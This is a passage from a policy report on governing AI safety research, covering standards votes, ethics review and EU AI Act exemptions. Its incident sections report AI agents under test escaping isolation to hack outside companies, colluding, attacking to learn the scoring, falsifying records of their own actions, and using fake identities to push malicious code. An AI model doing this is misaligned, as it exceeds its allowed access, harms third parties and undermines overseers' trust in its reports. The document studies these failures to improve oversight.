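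A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires companies to keep information on their models' energy use up to date, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Few officials would reject a whole code over one clause, so other organisers would do better to have lawyers compare a late draft with the relevant law while the chairs can still change the wording.

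The text also needed interpretation after it was approved. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the final text, interprets a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules and adds a detailed checklist. Anyone who publishes a definition of safety research should expect questions about its meaning and decide in advance who will answer them.

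### A formal standard

Standards organisations aim for consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, one per country. A body that wants an active role in a committee becomes a participating member, or P-member.

The procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026) divide a project into seven stages:

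1. Preliminary: the committee can spend up to 24 months exploring a subject that isn't ready for a standard. This stage is optional.
2. Proposal: P-members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to supply experts.
3. Preparatory: a working group writes a draft. National bodies appoint most of the experts, who act in a personal capacity.
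4. Committee: national bodies get between 8 and 16 weeks to comment on the draft.
5. Enquiry: national bodies consult people in their own countries and vote on a revised draft.
6. Approval: they vote yes or no on the final draft.
7. Publication.

To pass the enquiry stage, a draft ISO standard needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour. It also needs no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against, including votes from countries that took no part in developing the standard. Abstentions don't count.

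Suppose 30 P-members vote on a definition of AI safety research, with 21 for and 9 against. The draft has 70% support, which meets the two-thirds test. But 30% of the votes are against it, which is over the 25% cap, so the draft fails and goes back to the committee.

The draft would pass if two of its nine opponents switched sides, making the vote 23 to 7, with 23.3% against. It would also pass if two opponents abstained, leaving 7 of 28 votes against, or exactly 25%.

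If only P-members vote, the cap is the harder test, since it effectively requires 75% support. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries vote too. Suppose 12 P-members vote 7 to 5 for a draft, and 18 other countries all vote in favour. Only 5 of the 30 votes (16.7%) are against, so the draft meets the cap. It still fails, because only 58.3% of the P-members support it. The two-thirds rule prevents countries that didn't work on a standard from outvoting those that did.

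A failed vote can lead to a better text or just to more negotiation. In 2007, national bodies rejected a draft standard for Office Open XML, the file format that Microsoft Office uses. Quality Digest reported that delegates then met to deal with comments on the draft, after which countries had 30 days to change their votes. In the revised count, 75% of the participating members (P-members) voted in favour, and only 14% of all votes were against.

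ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. This limit is generous for a subject like AI. A working group that started in December 2023 could still have been drafting when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

IEEE, a professional association for engineers, also publishes standards, but its voters are individuals or organisations, not countries. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, voters choose a category such as producer, user or general interest, and no category can make up more than a third of the voting group. Votes stay open for at least 30 days, and IEEE can extend the first one by up to 60 days if fewer than 75% of the group respond. A draft needs approval from 75% of those who vote for or against it.

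Together, these rules stop any one group from passing a standard alone, but one group can still block a standard. In a group of 30, ten AI producers who all voted against a draft would limit its approval to 66.7%, even if everyone else supported it. However, a vote against a draft counts towards the approval rate only if it comes with a comment, which should propose wording that would change the voter's mind.

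If the drafters change the text, IEEE holds another vote. IEEE SA's *Recirculating a Standard* explains that voters can then address only the changed passages, anything those changes affect and objections that remain unresolved. This prevents people from reopening the whole document in every round, but someone who misses a problem in the first vote may not get another chance to raise it. An IEEE project normally has four years to finish.

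NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, often agrees its texts without a vote. It publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and decides what to change. For its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, NIST published drafts in March and August 2022 and the final version in January 2023. This process is much quicker than developing a formal standard, but people who disagree with the agency can't vote the text down.

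A small panel can borrow parts of these procedures. On a panel of ten, two people could write the definition, publish it for a month of comments and then put it to a vote of all the members under ISO's quarter rule. The definition would pass with two votes against it but go back to the drafters with three. That threshold seems about right for a definition that will be used to decide who gets money, since an objection shared by three of ten experts probably deserves another draft.

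### Planning for revision

Any definition written in 2026 will need changes, and it is easier to plan for them at the start. Singapore's organisers have held a conference each spring since 2025 and update the priorities afterwards. The 2026 edition opens with a summary of the changes, so a funder can see without comparing the two documents that the priorities now cover societal resilience. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years.

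The European Commission calls its guidelines on generative AI in research "living guidelines". European governments and research organisations developed them together, and the Commission launched them in 2024. In the third version, from May 2026, the Commission promised regular updates and linked to a feedback form. The Commission's notice, *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, described that revision as targeted and technical.

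The fourth version followed five months later, in October, and changed much more. The third version's introduction had listed reliability, honesty, respect and accountability as its main principles. In the fourth, the European Commission replaced that list with more practical advice to consider whether AI is the best tool for the task, take responsibility for the results, protect confidential information and disclose how AI was used. It also added a chapter on recent developments. The Commission stressed that the recommendations weren't new requirements and that AI doesn't change the principles of responsible research.

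Frequent revision keeps guidance useful but makes it harder to follow. A university that had trained its staff on the May version would have had to revise its slides by the autumn. This is a nuisance when the guidelines are voluntary, but it is unfair if grant applicants spend two months preparing a proposal and learn after the deadline that their topic no longer counts.

A funder can prevent this by numbering and dating each version, keeping old ones online and judging each application by the version in force when the call opened. It can also update some parts more often than others. The definition might stay the same for three years, while the panel reviews the list of topics every year and adds examples whenever reviewers disagree about a case. Urgent problems would still need a quicker route, such as a rapid consultation.

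### What consensus leaves out

Critics often object that consensus texts drop whatever is contested, and they are partly right. The Singapore Consensus sought broad agreement, so an idea that half the participants disliked was unlikely to become a priority, however promising. The EU's earlier expert group on AI similarly replaced "red lines" with "critical concerns" before publishing its ethics guidelines.

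In its 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report, the UK government told the writers to report where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Dissenting footnotes were also allowed, so a disputed claim could stay in the report with the dispute described next to it. However, only members of the government-nominated panel had a right to a footnote, and outside reviewers didn't. Dissenters also depend on readers noticing a footnote or an appendix in a very long document.

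This works less well for a definition. A report can present two views on how likely an AI system is to escape human control, but a funder considering Proposal C has to decide whether bias audits are eligible. Suppose seven of the ten panel members want to include them and three don't. Under the quarter rule, those three could block the whole definition over a topic that affects only a small share of applications.

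The panel could avoid this by voting on the core definition first and then on each disputed topic separately. It would publish a list of the topics that failed, with the vote counts and the main arguments on each side, so that applicants and others could tell which topics the panel had rejected and which it had overlooked. The funder could still decide to pay for bias audits, but it would have to do so openly, without claiming that the experts had agreed.

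## Setting ethical rules for how safety research is done

After a panel agrees which projects count as safety research, there must still be rules for how researchers may carry them out. Funders can set these rules through grant conditions, universities through their ethics committees, and AI developers through the terms on which they let outsiders test their models.

### Who can get hurt

Safety research can put people at risk who have nothing to do with it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in security tests broke into several companies' real systems. In another test, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project.

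Research participants can come to harm in more familiar ways. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization document on ethics review, describes Facebook's "emotional contagion" study. Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether this made their own posts sadder, and no independent committee reviewed the plan beforehand. Cornell University, whose researchers analysed the results, decided that its committee had nothing to review because the experiment had already taken place. A safety study of whether a chatbot manipulates its users could easily make the same mistake and start without independent review.

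Workers are easier to overlook. Red-teamers may spend weeks reading accounts of violence and abuse, and the raters in Proposal B, the plan to train a chatbot on people's preferences, could see similar material. WHO notes that it is unclear whether crowd workers, who label data through online platforms, count as human participants. If a committee decides they don't, it may never ask what they will have to read.

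Publication can hurt people long after a project ends. In New Zealand, a researcher with ethics approval removed patients' identities from a set of chest X-rays and shared them with researchers worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so anyone with identifiable images of the same patients could work out who they were. The hosting platforms were asked to remove the data, but removing it doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

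Some safety research also creates something dangerous on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and was willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. The experiment produced a model that nobody should release, but it also provided useful evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much worse behaviour.

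### What ethics committees cover

Ethics committees traditionally review research that involves direct interaction with people, changes their surroundings or uses data that could identify them. Proposals A and D, which study a model's internal workings and its ability to break into computers, do none of these things. Proposal C, the bias audit, would need review if the non-profit used real applicants' CVs, but probably not if it used made-up ones. The company behind Proposal B could describe its training as product improvement, and WHO warns that companies may not submit such work to a committee.

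The rules also vary by country. In the United States, research on health records that contain no identifying details falls outside the federal rules on human participants, but the Indian Council of Medical Research requires review even for secondary use of health data.

WHO gives three reasons why the committee system fits AI research badly, even when a project needs review. Committees examine a project before it starts, but many risks appear only later. They are supposed to check on running projects too, but often lack the resources. Committees are also local, so a study in several countries can get conflicting instructions. And many companies rely on internal reviewers or pay an outside committee, which may itself be a business.

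WHO discusses the option of sorting projects by risk, as the EU's AI Act does with AI systems, and having committees concentrate on the riskiest, but it doesn't prescribe the cutoffs. It also worries that reviewing every project would overwhelm committees, and suggests sharing the work with funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to data.

WHO wrote this document for health research, but sharing oversight makes even more sense for security tests. After a university committee approves a project, it may not hear about it again until the annual report. A funder can withhold the next payment if a laboratory ignores its conditions, and a developer can cut off access to the model within minutes.

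On 21 July 2026, WHO published its document and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test with no human participants.

### How Oxford revised its review

The University of Oxford is one of the few universities to have described how it changed its ethics review for AI. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop that the university's central ethics committee held in March 2024 with a network of researchers working on AI in health and care.

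The organisers invited people who build AI, people who use it in other research, ethics committee members, lawyers and philosophers. After two introductory talks, the group discussed what worked in the current system, what didn't and how to fix it. Four researchers who had applied for ethics approval and four committee members had prepared answers. Two people took notes, which the organisers turned into recommendations and sent to the participants for approval.

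The participants agreed that AI research didn't need a separate set of ethical principles. They also worried about overreaction, since a committee might treat a project as high-risk just because it used AI, even if the AI only helped to turn findings into artwork. They made seven recommendations:

1. Work out which types of AI research are high-risk and which are low-risk, and update the criteria regularly.
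2. Set up a panel of specialists to advise committees.
3. Train committee members.
4. Work with researchers and the public on clear explanations for participants.
5. Keep a register of AI studies and the problems they raise.
6. Try out a "rolling review" of projects that are likely to change a lot.
7. Evaluate whether the rolling review works.

When Kerasidou and colleagues published their account in December 2025, the university was setting up the panel and the register and monitoring applications to see whether a rolling review would help. It was still considering the training.

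Another committee could copy this procedure in a few months at little cost, but the results reflect who attended. Everyone came from one university, and the network that helped to run the workshop specialises in health. The participants discussed building "bad" AI to train "good" AI, but none of the themes in the published account concerns a model that attacks an outside company.

The first recommendation therefore matters most for safety research. Committees sort projects by features such as deception, vulnerable participants and risk of harm to participants. Proposal D would look low-risk by those criteria, and low-risk projects often get only a quick check by the committee's chair and staff. Better criteria would also include whether an AI system in the study can run code, reach a network, spend money or contact people.

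### Rules to borrow from other fields

Computer security researchers faced a similar gap in the 2000s, when they studied networks of hijacked computers whose owners didn't know about the research. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to address such problems. It takes three principles from medical research ethics (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds respect for law and the public interest. Researchers who follow it list everyone the work could affect, including people they will never meet, and plan how they would limit any damage. The report is voluntary and predates AI agents, but it is a better starting point for Proposal D than rules about participants because it covers everyone the research could affect.

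Conference codes have more force, because researchers want to publish. In its code, NeurIPS asks authors to consider how people could misuse their work and how to reduce the harm, and reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists. But authors submit a paper after the research is finished, so a conference could refuse to publish the results of Proposal D only after any break-in had already happened.

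In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and charities, made six recommendations on publishing AI research. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences early in a project and to praise colleagues who point out risks. It asked authors to disclose more about their work and discuss its consequences openly. It asked journals and conferences to consider those consequences in peer review and to use a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations are voluntary and include little on what to withhold. In 2023, the organisation published guidance for companies on releasing large models.

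Computer security has a more specific custom for hazardous findings. Researchers who discover a flaw tell the people who can fix it, give them some time, and then publish. This works well for a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards, but less well if the same prompt works on every chatbot or if anyone can download the model, because then no single company can fix the problem everywhere.

Biologists have argued about hazardous findings for longer than AI researchers have. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to leave out important details, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. By then, the work was finished and many people already knew the main result, so the US government tried to identify risky projects earlier.

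Its 2012 policy on dual-use research covered only experiments that used an agent or toxin from a list of 15 and might have any of seven effects, such as making a disease more transmissible. The list made the policy easy to apply but left gaps, such as the virus that causes SARS.

A 2017 framework took the opposite approach for the most dangerous work, covering research reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the health department hadn't explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. A scientist who expected an experiment to fail could therefore conclude that the rules didn't apply.

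The US government combined the two approaches in a 2024 policy with a longer list and a wider range of effects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order used another term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", and gave it its own definition. The American rules are therefore more useful as a record of what goes wrong than as a model.

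A list of models in an AI rule would go out of date even faster than a list of viruses. A rule based on what researchers expect would invite the same optimism as the 2017 framework. Conditions that a reviewer can check would be easier to use, such as whether the model can reach the internet and whether the laboratory has switched off the model's safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic's rules for outside testers now apply to anyone who tests an unreleased model with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, whatever the tester expects the model to do.

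### The testing incidents of 2026

All the incidents in this table happened during tests of how well AI models can hack. Developers run these tests before a release to find out what safeguards a model needs.

| Tester | Planned isolation | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No access to the open internet | Hugging Face, other outside organisations and OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic, with its partner Irregular | No internet access, but a mistake left it open | Several companies, including a security firm |
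| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Internet access allowed on purpose | An open-source project's maintainer and other GitHub users |

Meta and Google had similar problems. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a case, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered three companies' systems.

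OpenAI's case was the largest. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour first emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

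OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

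This was a much more independent check than a company's own report, but it had limits. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators' remit did not cover the company's own investigation process or planned fixes. METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. A funder could remove some of this pressure by making an outside investigation a condition of its grants, so that investigators don't depend on an invitation.

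After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, its Claude models got into a company's database and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security firm. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

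Anthropic initially thought these cases were closer to operational mistakes than alignment failures, partly because the models' written reasoning described the outside systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that it should have been more cautious about treating what a model wrote as evidence of what the model believed. An ethical rule could therefore require a quick report of what happened and who was affected, but allow more time to explain the cause.

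AISI's case shows that a specialist government body can make the same kind of mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into public software and used fake identities to win approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access because a skilled human attacker would have it. This was reasonable for weaker models, but AISI didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

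The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the Hugging Face case in its September brief. The panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and called for stronger safeguards, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). It looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity for models of incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered protection, but cautioned that these might not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

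### The rules that followed

OpenAI paused some work in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) lists the changes OpenAI had made by mid-August, including stricter isolation, continuous security testing and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) was still on hold at that point.

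Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the way the test environment was set up. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to follow these practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision and without internet access.
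- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network use throughout, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second statement may be false, and a model that finds a working connection could conclude that the internet it has reached is a simulation.

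AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Its guidelines already recommended matching the level of isolation to the test, so written guidelines weren't enough. Someone also has to check before each test that the laboratory has followed them.

These rules agree on most points, which is a good sign, but each organisation wrote its own after an embarrassing failure. The rules may also focus too much on security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's own results support this. In a simulated repeat of one incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of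 the time. Anthropic also found that a type of monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the original incident because the reasoning made it sound like a simulation, but its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

A model isolated from the internet may do worse than a real attacker would, so a developer might underestimate the danger. AISI hopes to keep tests somewhat realistic by controlling more precisely what a model can reach. But unsafe tests also delay research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had to add new safeguards before resuming them.

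### Reviewing Proposal D

Proposal D would build a practice network with known flaws and test whether a general-purpose model can break into it. The funder could appoint three reviewers, including a security engineer from outside the laboratory, and start with these questions. Whether the law exempts such a test is a separate matter.

| Question | Good answer | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
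| Who will use the result? | A developer choosing safeguards before a release | Nobody in particular |
| Does the model need the internet? | No, or only a short list of approved sites | Yes, without limits, for realism |
| Can each task be solved as intended? | Someone has checked every one | The laboratory assumes so |
| Who can stop a run? | A live monitor stops it and alerts a person | Staff will read the records afterwards |
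| What if the model reaches a real system? | Staff stop all runs, preserve the records and tell the owner | The laboratory has no plan |
| What will the laboratory publish? | Success rates and general lessons | Working attack methods |

A small pilot without problems is weak evidence that the test is safe, though the laboratory may offer it as proof. About 8% of AISI's runs involved unauthorised actions. If each of 20 pilot runs independently had the same 8% chance of an unauthorised action, the pilot would still have about a 19% chance of showing none.

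Rarer problems are even harder to rule out. If nothing goes wrong in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, it could still be as high as 3%, or about 30 failures in a full test of 1,000 runs. The incidents Anthropic reported in July involved only six of the 141,006 runs it searched. A pilot is a good way to find broken tasks and faulty monitors, but the laboratory still needs isolation that works when the model misbehaves.

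The reviewers could approve Proposal D on the condition that the practice network has no route to the internet and that a second person checks this before each batch of runs. The monitor should watch network traffic as well as the model's reasoning, since that reasoning can be a convincing but wrong account of what the model is doing. It should also work overnight, because single runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

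If a model reaches a real system, the laboratory should tell the owner as soon as it can identify them, and the funder within a day. Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations after identifying its first three incidents, and it still hadn't been able to reach one of them when it disclosed the incidents publicly. To protect the organisations, it withheld their names and most of the records, which is a sensible rule for other laboratories.

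The laboratory could publish the overall success rate, the test conditions and any mistakes that other testers should avoid. It should share the detailed records and the practice network only with people who need them, partly because a developer could use the network to train a model to hack better. If the model finds a previously unknown flaw in real software, the laboratory should tell the software's makers before anyone else.

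The reviewers should refuse outright any proposal to aim the model at real systems without their owners' permission, however useful the result would be. They should also refuse if an existing test already answers the question, or if the laboratory can't afford live monitoring. The chance that the model will succeed is not a reason to refuse, since the test is meant to find out whether it can.

Approval should cover one model and one test environment. If the laboratory later wants to test a more capable model, the reviewers should check the test environment's isolation again before testing starts.

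## Deciding which legal exemptions and privileges safety research gets

Research approved by an ethics panel may still face legal or contractual requirements. The laboratory behind Proposal D, the test of whether a model can break into computers, might have to give a regulator a risk assessment, or might violate a developer's terms of use by running the test. Lawmakers and companies sometimes exempt research from such requirements. These exemptions give people a reason to relabel their work, so a definition that was good enough for counting papers may not work for deciding who qualifies.

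Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with yearly sales of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million, which would give it a strong financial reason to hire lawyers to argue that a project was research.

### Two exemptions in the AI Act

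The AI Act contains two research exemptions, and neither mentions safety. Under Article 2(6), the Act doesn't apply to a system or model that someone has built and put into service specifically for science, with research and development in that field as its "sole purpose". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

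Article 2(6) exempts a tool as long as people use it only for science, while Article 2(8) exempts work on a future product until its release. A university that builds a model purely to study how neural networks represent grammar could rely on Article 2(6) for years. A company preparing a chatbot for sale can rely only on Article 2(8), and only until launch.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, a limit that Article 2(6) lacks. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, so a system's accidental escape probably doesn't count as real-world testing. The blog adds that calling a release a "beta" doesn't settle whether an exemption applies, because supplying a system for free or using it in-house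 can count as putting it into service.

Under Recital 25, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, an ordinary AI system doesn't become exempt just because a scientist uses it for research. Publishing research can also create duties. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the law doesn't account for how AI researchers release material online alongside their papers.

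### What the exemptions leave open inside a company

The AI Act doesn't define "scientific research and development". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) looks for a meaning in the EU's chemicals law, which also separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research can include scaling up production in a pilot plant.

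By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, contained and not directly aimed at a better product. Pistillo's examples include interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Training methods that patch weaknesses in current systems would instead be product research. Many funders would call that safety work too, so even excellent safety research can fall outside Article 2(6).

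Proposal A, the interpretability project, would probably qualify for an exemption if the university trained a model solely for the study. A borrowed commercial model would be harder to exempt. Proposal B, the plan to train a chatbot to follow instructions, is product research and would have to rely on Article 2(8).

The analogy with chemicals has limits. Pistillo notes that the Large Hadron Collider is used for pure science on an enormous scale, so size can't settle whether a project counts as research. Purpose is also hard to judge, since a general discovery about training may be used in a product a year later.

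Article 2(8) raises a different problem, because a company can use a model heavily without selling it. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. Pistillo argues that a developer who gives a new system to its own staff in the Union has put it into service and so loses the exemption, even if no customer sees the system.

For general-purpose models, the law's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market, so Pistillo also relies on Recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An American company could be covered if its European staff used the system or its output.

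The law firm Weil starts from the opposite presumption, that the AI Act generally doesn't cover models used only internally. It makes exceptions for models that are essential for providing a product or service, or that affect individuals' rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* has similar wording. The two presumptions would probably lead to the same result for a model that engineers depend on to run a commercial service, but could lead to different results for one that only helps staff plan experiments.

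Existing guidance doesn't resolve this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concern the duties of model providers and count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, as PPC Land reports. This seems to conflict with an exemption for everything before release. One way to reconcile them is to require any company that eventually releases a model to have managed its risks from the start, but that requirement wouldn't cover a prototype that a company never releases.

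In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission acknowledges that stakeholders want clearer advice on both exemptions, and it promises to make this a priority. It singles out medicines and medical devices, so the advice may be of limited use to someone testing whether a model can hack.

### The first enforcement test

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

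In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models could break out of the environments they ran in.

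Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report and gives both sides of the legal argument. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the AI Act during testing, but said the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

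Scannell has the better argument about the wording. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The official's rule is sensible policy, but nothing in the exemption ends it when a model escapes. The rule would also make a company's duties depend on where the damage happened to occur, even though the company should have taken precautions beforehand.

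The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already using the model internally. Andrš (2026) argues in the legal publication Lawfare (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*) that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they never released it. An investigator should therefore ask whether OpenAI's staff, particularly in Europe, had been using the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in for ordinary work before the test. If the prototype had only run in tests, OpenAI's case for the exemption would be much stronger.

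OpenAI might also argue that the prototype wasn't legally a general-purpose AI model. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could reply that the model already counted as on the market under Recital 97, but that again depends on how OpenAI used it.

Officials don't seem to treat everything that happens in testing as exempt. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable too, but that future incidents may not be. If regulators learn about escapes only when companies choose to disclose them, they can't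 easily tell whether an exemption is too generous.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

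Research exempt from the AI Act is still subject to other laws, whatever the Commission decides. Recital 25 states that research should still follow ethical standards and applicable EU law. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, in a case that OpenAI calls "completely without merit".

### Talks among competitors

Competition law raises the same labelling problem when rival developers discuss safety. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on things like prices or output, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Explaining to a rival how a model escaped from a test is very different from such an agreement, but agreeing to delay the next model is much closer to one, because customers would have to wait longer for a better product, whatever the reason for the delay.

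In September 2026, Soares reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

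In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough for a case like the subscribers' to go ahead without facts suggesting an agreement. Public praise for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of an agreement, but notes from a private meeting about release dates would be much stronger. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to worry about safety talks without a fixed agenda.

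Altman's position is easier to defend for exchanges about test methods, incidents and failed safeguards. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in computer security in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei's request makes more sense if the talks might lead to a joint slowdown.

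Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, and the respondents aren't a random sample of the profession. Still, guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing. Congress could stop such suits by passing an exemption.

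Companies could abuse a waiver for "safety talks" by using the talks to discuss launch dates. A narrower waiver would list the permitted topics, such as incident reports and ways to test for dangerous abilities, and rule out prices, customers and release plans. The companies could keep minutes and give them to the regulator. If they concluded that everyone should slow down, they could take the evidence to a government, which can impose a limit on all developers without a private deal between them.

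### Protection and access for outside researchers

Outside researchers need protection from the companies whose models they test. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may lose the account needed to confirm it and may worry about being sued.

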